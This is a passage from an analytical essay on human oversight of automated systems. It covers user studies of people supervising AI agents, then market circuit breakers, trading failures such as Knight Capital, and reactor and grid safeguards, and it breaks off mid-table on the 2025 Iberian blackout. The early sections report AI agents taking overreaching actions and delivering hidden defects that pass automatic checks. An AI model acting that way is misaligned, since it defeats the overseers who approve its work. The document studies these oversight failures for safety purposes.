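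Even the most careful arrangement let through two-fifths of the overreaching actions, although the agent waited for every answer. The group that had to review every action spent about eight seconds on each decision. The second group spent about 12 seconds but was no better at refusing the same seven actions. The extra time may still have helped, because the model had already dealt with many of the easy decisions.

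Most of the rules the third group set in advance only put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. A rule of "never" for private data would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking anything the agent needed to do, but only ten of 35 people chose it. They couldn't know this when they set the rule, so keeping the decision open was reasonable. The result is therefore weak evidence against advance limits in general, but better evidence that people find it hard to commit to broad ones. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

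Advance control may work better when it concerns a particular task. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies based on plans were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but their advantage was smaller and less reliable when people had to stop such an action once it was visible. The researchers also found that intervention depended on whether people recognised that a risky moment required their judgement, and not only on which controls they had.

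### Understanding what an agent has done

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether supervisors do much better when they have plenty of time. Each of 36 people who could program in Python used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it or question the agent for as long as they liked before handing it over.

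Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily show this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero, but would still have to realise what this meant and correct the code.

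The researchers traced how far each participant got, which makes it possible to divide the 43 failures among the three bottlenecks:

- In 34, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. Six of these relied on the automatic checks alone, 23 involved only general checks, and five tested for a plausible but different problem.
- In five, the evidence appeared on the screen but the participant didn't recognise what it meant.
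- In four, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

About four-fifths of the failures therefore happened before there was anything to notice. They were still partly failures of understanding, because people have to know how a balance could go wrong to think of testing a refund. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

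Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the additional time presumably went into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led to a fix in the other tasks. Participants' confidence gave little warning of failure, since in 79 percent of the failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

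Better displays are an obvious remedy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

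The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people caught 39 percent of wrong answers and took 427 seconds on average. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they caught 65 percent but took 542 seconds. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, an impression that a flowchart easily gives.

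For the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the evidence. People took 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 using the older display, although with so few participants this difference could be chance. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 before. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before. The new display may have helped people catch errors faster, but it did little to help them catch more.

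These results go against the simplest reading of Bainbridge, that speed is the whole problem. In these studies the machine stopped and waited for people to check it, and they still missed many of the errors. They also found many, so "impossible" is too strong for machines that pause. A pause gives overseers time to act, but they still have to work out what to look for.

### Making approvers commit first

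Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that the problem will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's work all day practises the work itself less, so she gradually loses the skill she needs to judge it. Tired approvers also accept whatever reads fluently. If developers use those approvals to train the next model, it may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, making approvers even more passive.

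Existing studies support some steps of this argument better than others. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Mitchell and colleagues report that some of them treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, which is the shortcut that failed in the Python experiment. The feedback loop through training, however, is a prediction about what developers might cause, and the paper offers no experiment on it.

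Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including having approvers record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. An approver might, for instance, have to write down which customers are due a refund before she sees the agent's list. This should stop the recommendation from becoming the starting point for her judgement, and it leaves a record that others can audit. At important moments, the system could also prompt approvers to state what assumption their approval rests on, or what evidence would change their minds.

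The main experimental support comes from a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which Mitchell and colleagues cite. In the study, 199 people tried to choose ingredients that would make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Overall, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that simply displayed the suggestion with an explanation, but people liked them less.

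This is reasonable evidence that deciding first can reduce automation bias. But the participants made separate choices about meals, and each choice came with a single suggestion. Someone overseeing an agent may have to judge a step that makes sense only in light of the nineteen before it. The study also doesn't test whether writing down reasons helps more than writing down an answer.

The remedy also takes time. If writing down a view took 20 seconds, it would add six minutes to Yan's 18 approvals, which took less than two and a half minutes in total. The remedy therefore suits a few consequential actions better than many small ones. It also wouldn't have helped the programmers who never thought of refunds, because their own views would have left them out too.

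The paper also proposes a more direct way to address noticing, in which organisations plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether overseers catch them. The Python experiment gives some support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if it holds, a planted error would keep people alert only briefly, and organisations would have to plant many.

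Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That difference is real, but the Python study gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen which of their earlier solutions had failed. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. The experimenters could easily give this feedback because they had planted the defects, but it is much harder to give when nobody knows where the defects are.

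### Rare faults, trained crews and long routine

Faults in the laboratory are far more common than most organisations would tolerate. In the Python study, four of every six tasks contained one, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach. If a real agent made a serious error once in 1,000 tasks, each participant would have to review about 2,000 tasks to see two of them. At six minutes per task, that would take 200 hours, far longer than any experiment described here.

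These experiments could overstate or understate how carefully people supervise machines in practice. One of the programmers suspected a trap after seeing her first results and checked more carefully, which people are less likely to do after a year without a fault. Another said the tasks felt unimportant and that he would have tried harder if more had depended on them. Low stakes may also have affected Yan's participants, who were protecting an imaginary person's money and messages.

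Most of the participants also worked alone with little practice. Airline pilots and plant operators, by contrast, rehearse failures together, and one can watch the instruments while another works through a checklist. Reactor designers allow such crews a minimum time before safety depends on their actions. Drivers respond faster after a single practice takeover, which suggests that training matters a great deal. It also means that averages from repeated trials may underestimate how long someone takes to respond in a first real emergency.

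Experiments that last minutes or hours also can't show the effects of months of routine. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described stepping back as their confidence in an agent grew. Approval rates from deployed AI tools can show whether many people do this, but can't show on their own whether it is a mistake. Suppose an agent's errors fall from 50 in every 1,000 tasks to five, while the share its overseer catches falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. She has become much worse at checking, but she now misses only four or five errors in every 1,000 tasks, down from 20. Whether the change is safe depends on how bad the remaining errors are and whether anyone can still undo them.

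## The record of financial markets

Financial markets can provide evidence from years of routine operation, which laboratory experiments lack. Programs have traded in them for decades under public rules, and exchanges log every order, so regulators can often reconstruct a failure to the second. The people in charge are trained and can lose a great deal of money if they miss something.

### The main safeguards

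On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 23 percent. A year later US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers. All trading in shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7 percent below its previous close, and again if it falls 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. The trigger is a form of regulation, and the halt is a form of pacing because it gives people time to find out what has happened, look for errors in their own systems and decide whether to buy.

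Single shares had no uniform halt of this kind until June 2010, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, approved one. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Some people would already have traded at the bad price before the halt. In 2013 exchanges began replacing this rule with price bands, known as limit up–limit down, which prevent such trades. For most large companies, a share can't trade more than 5 percent above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If buyers or sellers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

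The band is a constraint, and the pause that may follow is pacing. Because the band moves with the average price, it limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. A share that loses 3 percent every five minutes will lose about 17 percent in half an hour without ever touching the lower edge.

Other safeguards apply to individual firms. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers with direct access to US exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. These limits are also constraints. The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires similar limits and a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. A person who uses the kill function exercises direct command, but only over trades that have not yet happened. RTS 6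 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, but this shortens only the first part of intervention time.

### 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated. The account below follows the executive summary of the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, as reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

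By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the market. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the contracts sold. The group had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand.

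Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price fell about 3 percent. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, had bought some of the contracts and now began to resell them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds.

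**2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds.

**2:45:33.** Trading resumed, prices steadied, and the E-Mini soon began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

The program was a feedback loop with the wrong target. Its owner presumably wanted to avoid selling more than the market could absorb, but the program measured volume, which rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If this trading raises volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's sales rise from 900 to 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

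People watching the market might also have looked at the wrong quantity. An SEC speech that October reported that the volume of orders close to the current price had stayed stable through the morning and most of the afternoon. The orders further away, which would have to absorb a large sale, had thinned out.

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program ran. But volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the fund's program sold about 35,000. Without the program, the imbalance might have disappeared, unless the buyers had also behaved differently.

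The high-frequency traders don't seem to have malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared the traders' activity on the day of the crash with that of the previous three days and found that its pattern did not change when prices fell. A supervisor checking one of these firms for unusual behaviour would therefore have had little reason to intervene.

### What the five-second pause did

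A five-second trading pause is too short for a person to understand a market crash. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took five times as long to resume control of a car. But the pause gave other programs, and people who already wanted to buy, time to place orders. CME Group testified that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second before the pause and rose more than 40 points after it.

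The timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because a safeguard that acts only during extreme falls will often act near the lowest price, where prices may rebound anyway. However, the fund's program was still selling as prices rose, so the recovery didn't depend on the main seller stopping. I think the pause probably helped by interrupting the exchange of contracts among fast traders while buyers returned. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but that members warned five seconds might be too short for traders to understand major news.

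A different kind of pause made the second part of the crash worse. At about 2:45, the systems of many firms that normally stood ready to buy individual shares stopped automatically so that people could assess the situation. They had to consider whether their data were wrong, how much they had already lost, and whether exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some firms withdrew, while others switched to manual trading but could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

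Each firm acted prudently when it stopped trading, but other people's sell orders kept arriving. A market-wide pause holds back both buyers and sellers, whereas these pauses removed mainly buyers. Some shares then traded for a penny because firms that were required to post a price had posted prices at which they never expected to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

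Exchanges cancelled all of those trades after the market closed, so an investor who had sold at a penny got her shares back even though nobody could have stopped the sale. The ability to undo trades increased the time to harm, much as a bank's recall period would for the refund agent. But fear of cancellation was also one reason firms hesitated to buy during the crash, since a firm that bought shares and sold others to offset the risk could have one trade cancelled and be left with the other.

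### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In the 2010 crash, no one person was in charge of all the programs. Knight Capital's failure two years later, described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), involved one system at one firm, and its staff were present throughout.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. From 27 July, technicians installed new code on seven of its eight servers. They missed the eighth, and nobody checked their work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same signal that had once started Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterward.

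At 8:01, before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account, but they couldn't tell where the positions came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

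After 9:30, technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15. By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own, and it lost more than $460 million.

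Knight's staff failed at the same three points as the overseers in the experiments. They had almost an hour and a half to notice the fault from the emails, but didn't. After the market opened, they noticed the positions but didn't understand them. When they acted, they made things worse because they had guessed the wrong cause.

Knight's staff had very little time to intervene. The firm's unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the system would have passed the internal account's $2 million limit in less than a second, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring program did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

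A much simpler safeguard could have worked without anyone diagnosing the fault. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS, Knight's order router, with those that entered it. An automatic rule could then have stopped the system once it had bought more shares than a customer had ordered. Checks earlier in the process wouldn't have helped, because all 212 customer orders were genuine and the error arose afterwards. Knight did limit the prices of some orders, but not those that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

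Staff could also have disconnected SMARS before they knew what was wrong. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this, and stopping a system that handled at least 1 percent of trading in US-listed shares would have had an obvious downside. A kill function that only cancelled unexecuted orders might have achieved little, because exchanges had already executed the orders that did most of the damage, and SMARS kept sending new ones. The function would have had to stop SMARS from sending more orders.

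Rule 15c3-5 was already in force. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had not asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk accidentally traded on test data, and it had responded mainly by preventing that particular mistake from recurring. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

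### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

Knight had too few limits connected to its trading. Citigroup's London business had many, but a trader could dismiss most of them. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, fined the business £27.8 million and described the events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but at 8:54 typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. This created an order for $444 billion. Because a price feed was missing, the system used −1 as the price of each unit, so the value the trader checked was −58,000,000, almost exactly the number the trader expected.

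At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. By the Bank of England's count, 65 were hard blocks, which nobody at the desk could override, and these stopped orders worth $248 billion. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode all at once. Another window then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

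A later system blocked another $7 billion. The rest went to a program designed to spread the sales over the day. Other automatic controls suspended many of the orders as they ran. At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk report, saw a large and growing negative position that should have been positive, and found the mistake. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

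| Safeguard | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on single items in the order | Hard | Stopped $248 billion |
| Warnings about size, in one window | Advisory | Trader overrode all of them |
| Final confirmation showing $196 billion | Advisory | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Suspensions during trading | Automatic | Stopped orders worth $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Advisory | Nobody passed them on before the trader cancelled |

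Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of such an order to $4 billion since 2013. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. This is good evidence that hard limits work better than warnings, at least for mistakes this large. But a $4 billion limit would still have allowed an order more than 60 times as large as the trader intended, and a much lower limit might have stopped genuine orders.

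The warnings may have failed partly because there were so many. A trader who often sees harmless warnings learns to dismiss them, and in this window a trader could dismiss 600 as easily as one. Only one soft block was supposed to show the total, and it displayed a message that the total couldn't be calculated because of the missing data. A safer design would refuse an order whose value the system can't determine, though traders couldn't then sell whenever a data feed failed.

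Even automatic limits need someone to maintain them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved by a set percentage after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The 5 percent threshold would have stopped more of the sales.

The most effective safeguard may have been the slow pace of the selling program, which nobody intended as a safeguard. Citigroup had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order. The trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem and another three and a half to understand it and act, which would have been far too late if the program had sold everything at once.

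### Price movements too short for people

The three cases above lasted minutes, but many smaller crashes are over before anyone could notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; final version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for such events. They counted a crash or a spike if the price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 thousandths of a second.

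The paper's main claim is that trading changes in kind when it happens faster than people can react. The sizes of events longer than about a second followed a power law, in which large events are rare but not as rare as a bell curve would suggest. This pattern is common in ordinary price movements. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern broke down. They interpret this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

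Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader chooses among 2^(m+1) simple strategies based on the last *m* price movements. Fast programs must be simple, so *m* is small and many programs use the same strategy. If 1,000 traders look at the last 12 movements, they have 8,192 strategies and the typical price swing is about 30 units. If they look at only the last three, they have 16 strategies and the typical swing is at least 144 units, because large groups buy or sell together.

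The data show prices but not who traded, so they can't establish that machines crowding together caused these events. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that testing other explanations may require the traders' identities. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon argued in 2012 that the structure of the US market caused the events, in particular a type of order that lets a trader sweep through the available prices on one exchange without waiting for better ones elsewhere. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders usually dampened extreme price movements by trading against them, but not when several shares moved at once.

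*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events in different years and found that liquidity, the supply of orders ready to trade, plays a dominant role. This supports the view that a large order meeting few offers can be enough to cause one. It doesn't rule out crowding, since many programs might withdraw their offers at the same time and leave few offers in the market.

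No person could have stopped a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds, whatever its cause, but the dispute over the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If trading programs are too similar, adding traders with different strategies should help, as Johnson and colleagues propose. If too few orders are available, a price band should prevent the worst trades, even if no one knows which programs were involved.

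### When halts cause trouble

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asia and Europe, US price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC staff's count. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its contents by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of the shares stop trading, traders can't do this safely, so they stop buying the fund. Its price falls, the fund halts too, and it may reopen with so few buyers that it soon halts again. Some funds traded at least a fifth below the value of the shares they held.

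Each price band enforced its own limit correctly, but halting one security removed information that traders needed to price another. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt to give prices more time to settle.

The prospect of a halt can also make prices fall faster. Suppose a fund must sell shares by the end of the day, and the market is down 6 percent, with trading set to halt if the fall reaches 7 percent. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell, so it sells now. Others do the same, and the market reaches the threshold sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that it can arise even when traders act sensibly. Using a more recent model, Hui Chen and colleagues also found that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

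On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5 percent and ended trading for the day when it fell 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon, about six minutes of trading apart. It reached both again on 7 January, and trading ended within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night. After the first halt, people had a strong reason to sell immediately, because a further fall of two percentage points would lock everyone out for the day. But the market was already falling, so one can't attribute the whole decline to the breaker.

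Evidence from other markets is mixed. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by David Cho and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper daily limit, with weaker evidence of this magnet effect near the lower one. In March 2020, falls in US share prices triggered a 15-minute halt on four days but never reached the second threshold, six percentage points further down. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, so their findings are weaker evidence than those of an independent study. Still, the comparison with China suggests that the distance between thresholds matters, and that a short halt is less of a threat than being unable to sell until the next day.

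An overseer of any strategic system could face the same problem. If a program's objective depends on finishing a task before its budget runs out or its access ends, it may act faster as it nears the limit. A limit that nobody can predict exactly would reduce this incentive but also make honest planning harder.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A halt slows a market only in an emergency, but some exchanges slow every order. IEX, a US exchange, passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to update prices on certain orders before a faster trader can take advantage of outdated prices. A person who needs a second to react would need a delay nearly 3,000 times as long to intervene.

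In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change, called frequent batch auctions. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so when news changes the value of a share, the first program to arrive can trade at the outdated price. Under the proposal, the exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then execute them together at one price. Programs that arrived within the same interval would have to compete on price, and being a microsecond faster would usually gain them nothing.

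Both designs are forms of pacing, but they are meant to reduce the advantage of speed among machines, and neither leaves time for a person to judge a trade. They could help overseers indirectly. A check at the last point before an order leaves a firm, which Knight lacked, takes a little time. That delay may lose the firm trades when orders compete by the microsecond, but it makes almost no difference if the exchange waits a tenth of a second anyway.

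Batch trading at intervals of several seconds is feasible. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading like most other large exchanges. For people to approve each trade, the pause would have to last minutes, and investors would have no current price during that time.

### Recent halts and reviews

Markets fell on 7 April 2025 after the United States announced new tariffs, and the falls triggered safeguards in several countries. In Japan, a circuit breaker interrupted trading in share-index futures. South Korea used a rule called the sidecar, which stops orders from trading programs for five minutes but lets people keep trading. The sidecar is an unusually direct form of pacing because it applies only to the participants that people can't keep up with.

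In New York the same day, a false report that the tariffs would be delayed helped move the S&P 500 from a loss of more than 4 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent. Prices fell back after the White House denied the report. The market-wide circuit breakers didn't trigger because they respond only to falls of at least 7 percent from the previous close, and the index never fell that far.

Cryptocurrency exchanges had no shared halts in October 2025. After another tariff announcement that month, they automatically closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had financed with borrowed money, mostly within a day. Each forced sale lowered prices and could cause more forced sales. Heavy borrowing was probably the main reason for the large losses, so a halt might only have delayed some of them, but it would have given people time to add money or to buy.

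Regulators have concentrated on controls inside firms. The crash of May 2022 raised doubts about pre-trade limits, and in January 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority asked national supervisors to examine how firms use them. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading firms, which found gaps in testing and documentation at some firms.

Nasdaq announced in March 2025 that it planned to trade shares 24 hours a day, five days a week. At the time, US price bands and market-wide circuit breakers applied only during the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. At night there are usually fewer orders, which makes sudden price movements more likely, and fewer staff to notice them.

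## The record of reactors, power grids and aircraft

Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the 2010 stock market crash after the market closed. A plane crash or a reactor meltdown can't be reversed, so engineers in these fields have to settle beforehand which decisions to leave to machines and which to people. Automatic systems usually handle the first seconds or minutes after a fault, when the main task is to keep things safe, while people do the slower work of finding out what went wrong.

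### Reactor trips and the 30-minute rule

A fault in a nuclear reactor can become dangerous within seconds, so the first response is automatic. Instruments measure quantities such as the reactor's power, temperature and coolant pressure. If one of these crosses a limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down, which engineers call a trip. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Many plants have four sensors for each quantity and trip when any two readings cross the limit, so one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

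A reactor that has shut down automatically still needs cooling, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of full power. When the Spanish grid collapsed in April 2025, the four reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered their cooling systems. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors also shut down as designed, but a tsunami disabled most of the generators and three cores melted.

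Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that if a reactor fault could become dangerous within about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and nobody should need to act for about the first 30 minutes.

The figure is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they understand the situation. It doesn't come from measurements of how long operators take. ONR counts the time from when the control room receives a signal that protection is needed, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts it from the fault itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

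Suppose a leak will damage the fuel unless someone starts a pump within 35 minutes of the first alarm. Analysts estimate that operators need 12 minutes to understand the problem and 10 to start the pump, so they should finish after 22 minutes. Under the 30-minute rule, the analysts must assume the operators don't begin work on the pump until minute 30 and finish at minute 40, five minutes too late. The design fails, even though most crews would probably succeed. The designers could make the pump start automatically, or install a larger water tank so that the plant can do without the pump for 50 minutes. If the operators needed 45 minutes to understand the problem, the analysts would have to use 45 instead of 30.

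The rule therefore stops designers from relying on people to respond quickly. They have to lengthen the time to harm or design a first response that doesn't need a person. ONR allows exceptions for simpler work. A crane driver who is already controlling a load may be given less than 30 minutes to respond, because few faults are possible and the right response is always to stop the crane.

Operators may still act during the half hour. They can start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off or weakening one that is working correctly while it is still needed. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators misread a gauge as showing too much water and reduced the flow within another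 three minutes. A light on their panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

### How grids hold their frequency

A power grid has no equivalent of a reactor trip, because a shutdown is what its operators want to avoid. They have to balance supply and demand while the grid runs. They can measure the balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which in Europe should be 50 hertz. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Several layers of control then respond.

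| Layer | Typical timing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Heavy spinning generators resist slowing and give up some of their stored energy |
| Automatic frequency response | Seconds to minutes | Power stations and batteries change their output to correct the frequency |
| Load shedding | Within a second of crossing a threshold, such as 49 hertz | Relays cut off some customers to reduce demand |
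| Dispatchers | Minutes | Control-room staff start other plants, change exports and reroute power |

Load shedding is a last resort, but it comes before the dispatchers in the table because an emergency may not leave them time to act. A simple formula gives the speed at which the frequency starts to fall:

Hertz lost per second = 50 × lost power ÷ (2 × H × capacity of the spinning generators)

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the generators could supply their full output from the energy of their rotation alone. If generators with a capacity of 30 gigawatts have an H of 4 seconds and a 50-hertz grid loses 1.5 gigawatts of generation, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.31 hertz a second. It would reach 49 hertz in 3.2 seconds if nothing else responded. Doubling the inertia would double this to 6.4 seconds. This form of pacing would still leave a dispatcher too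 little time to act, but it could give the automatic frequency response enough time to prevent load shedding.

All these layers regulate frequency, which is nearly the same across a connected grid. Voltage varies from place to place and needs separate, local controls, which failed in Spain in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Understanding the failure requires some knowledge of reactive power, which Bialek (2026) explains for non-specialists in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. In an alternating-current circuit, coils and capacitors repeatedly store energy and return it. This back-and-forth flow, called reactive power, does no useful work overall, but it affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long power line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and can produce it when lightly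 loaded, so voltages tend to rise when less power flows.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the Spanish grid swung back and forth in two episodes, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Following a protocol they shared with their French colleagues, dispatchers reconnected ten power lines, reduced exports to France, and switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The swings died down, but all three measures raised the voltage.

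By 12:32 the voltage was back within the normal European range. The sequence below combines Bialek's account with *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller plants lose 208. Net demand on local grids rises by about 317, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off. |
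| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, losing 727 megawatts. |
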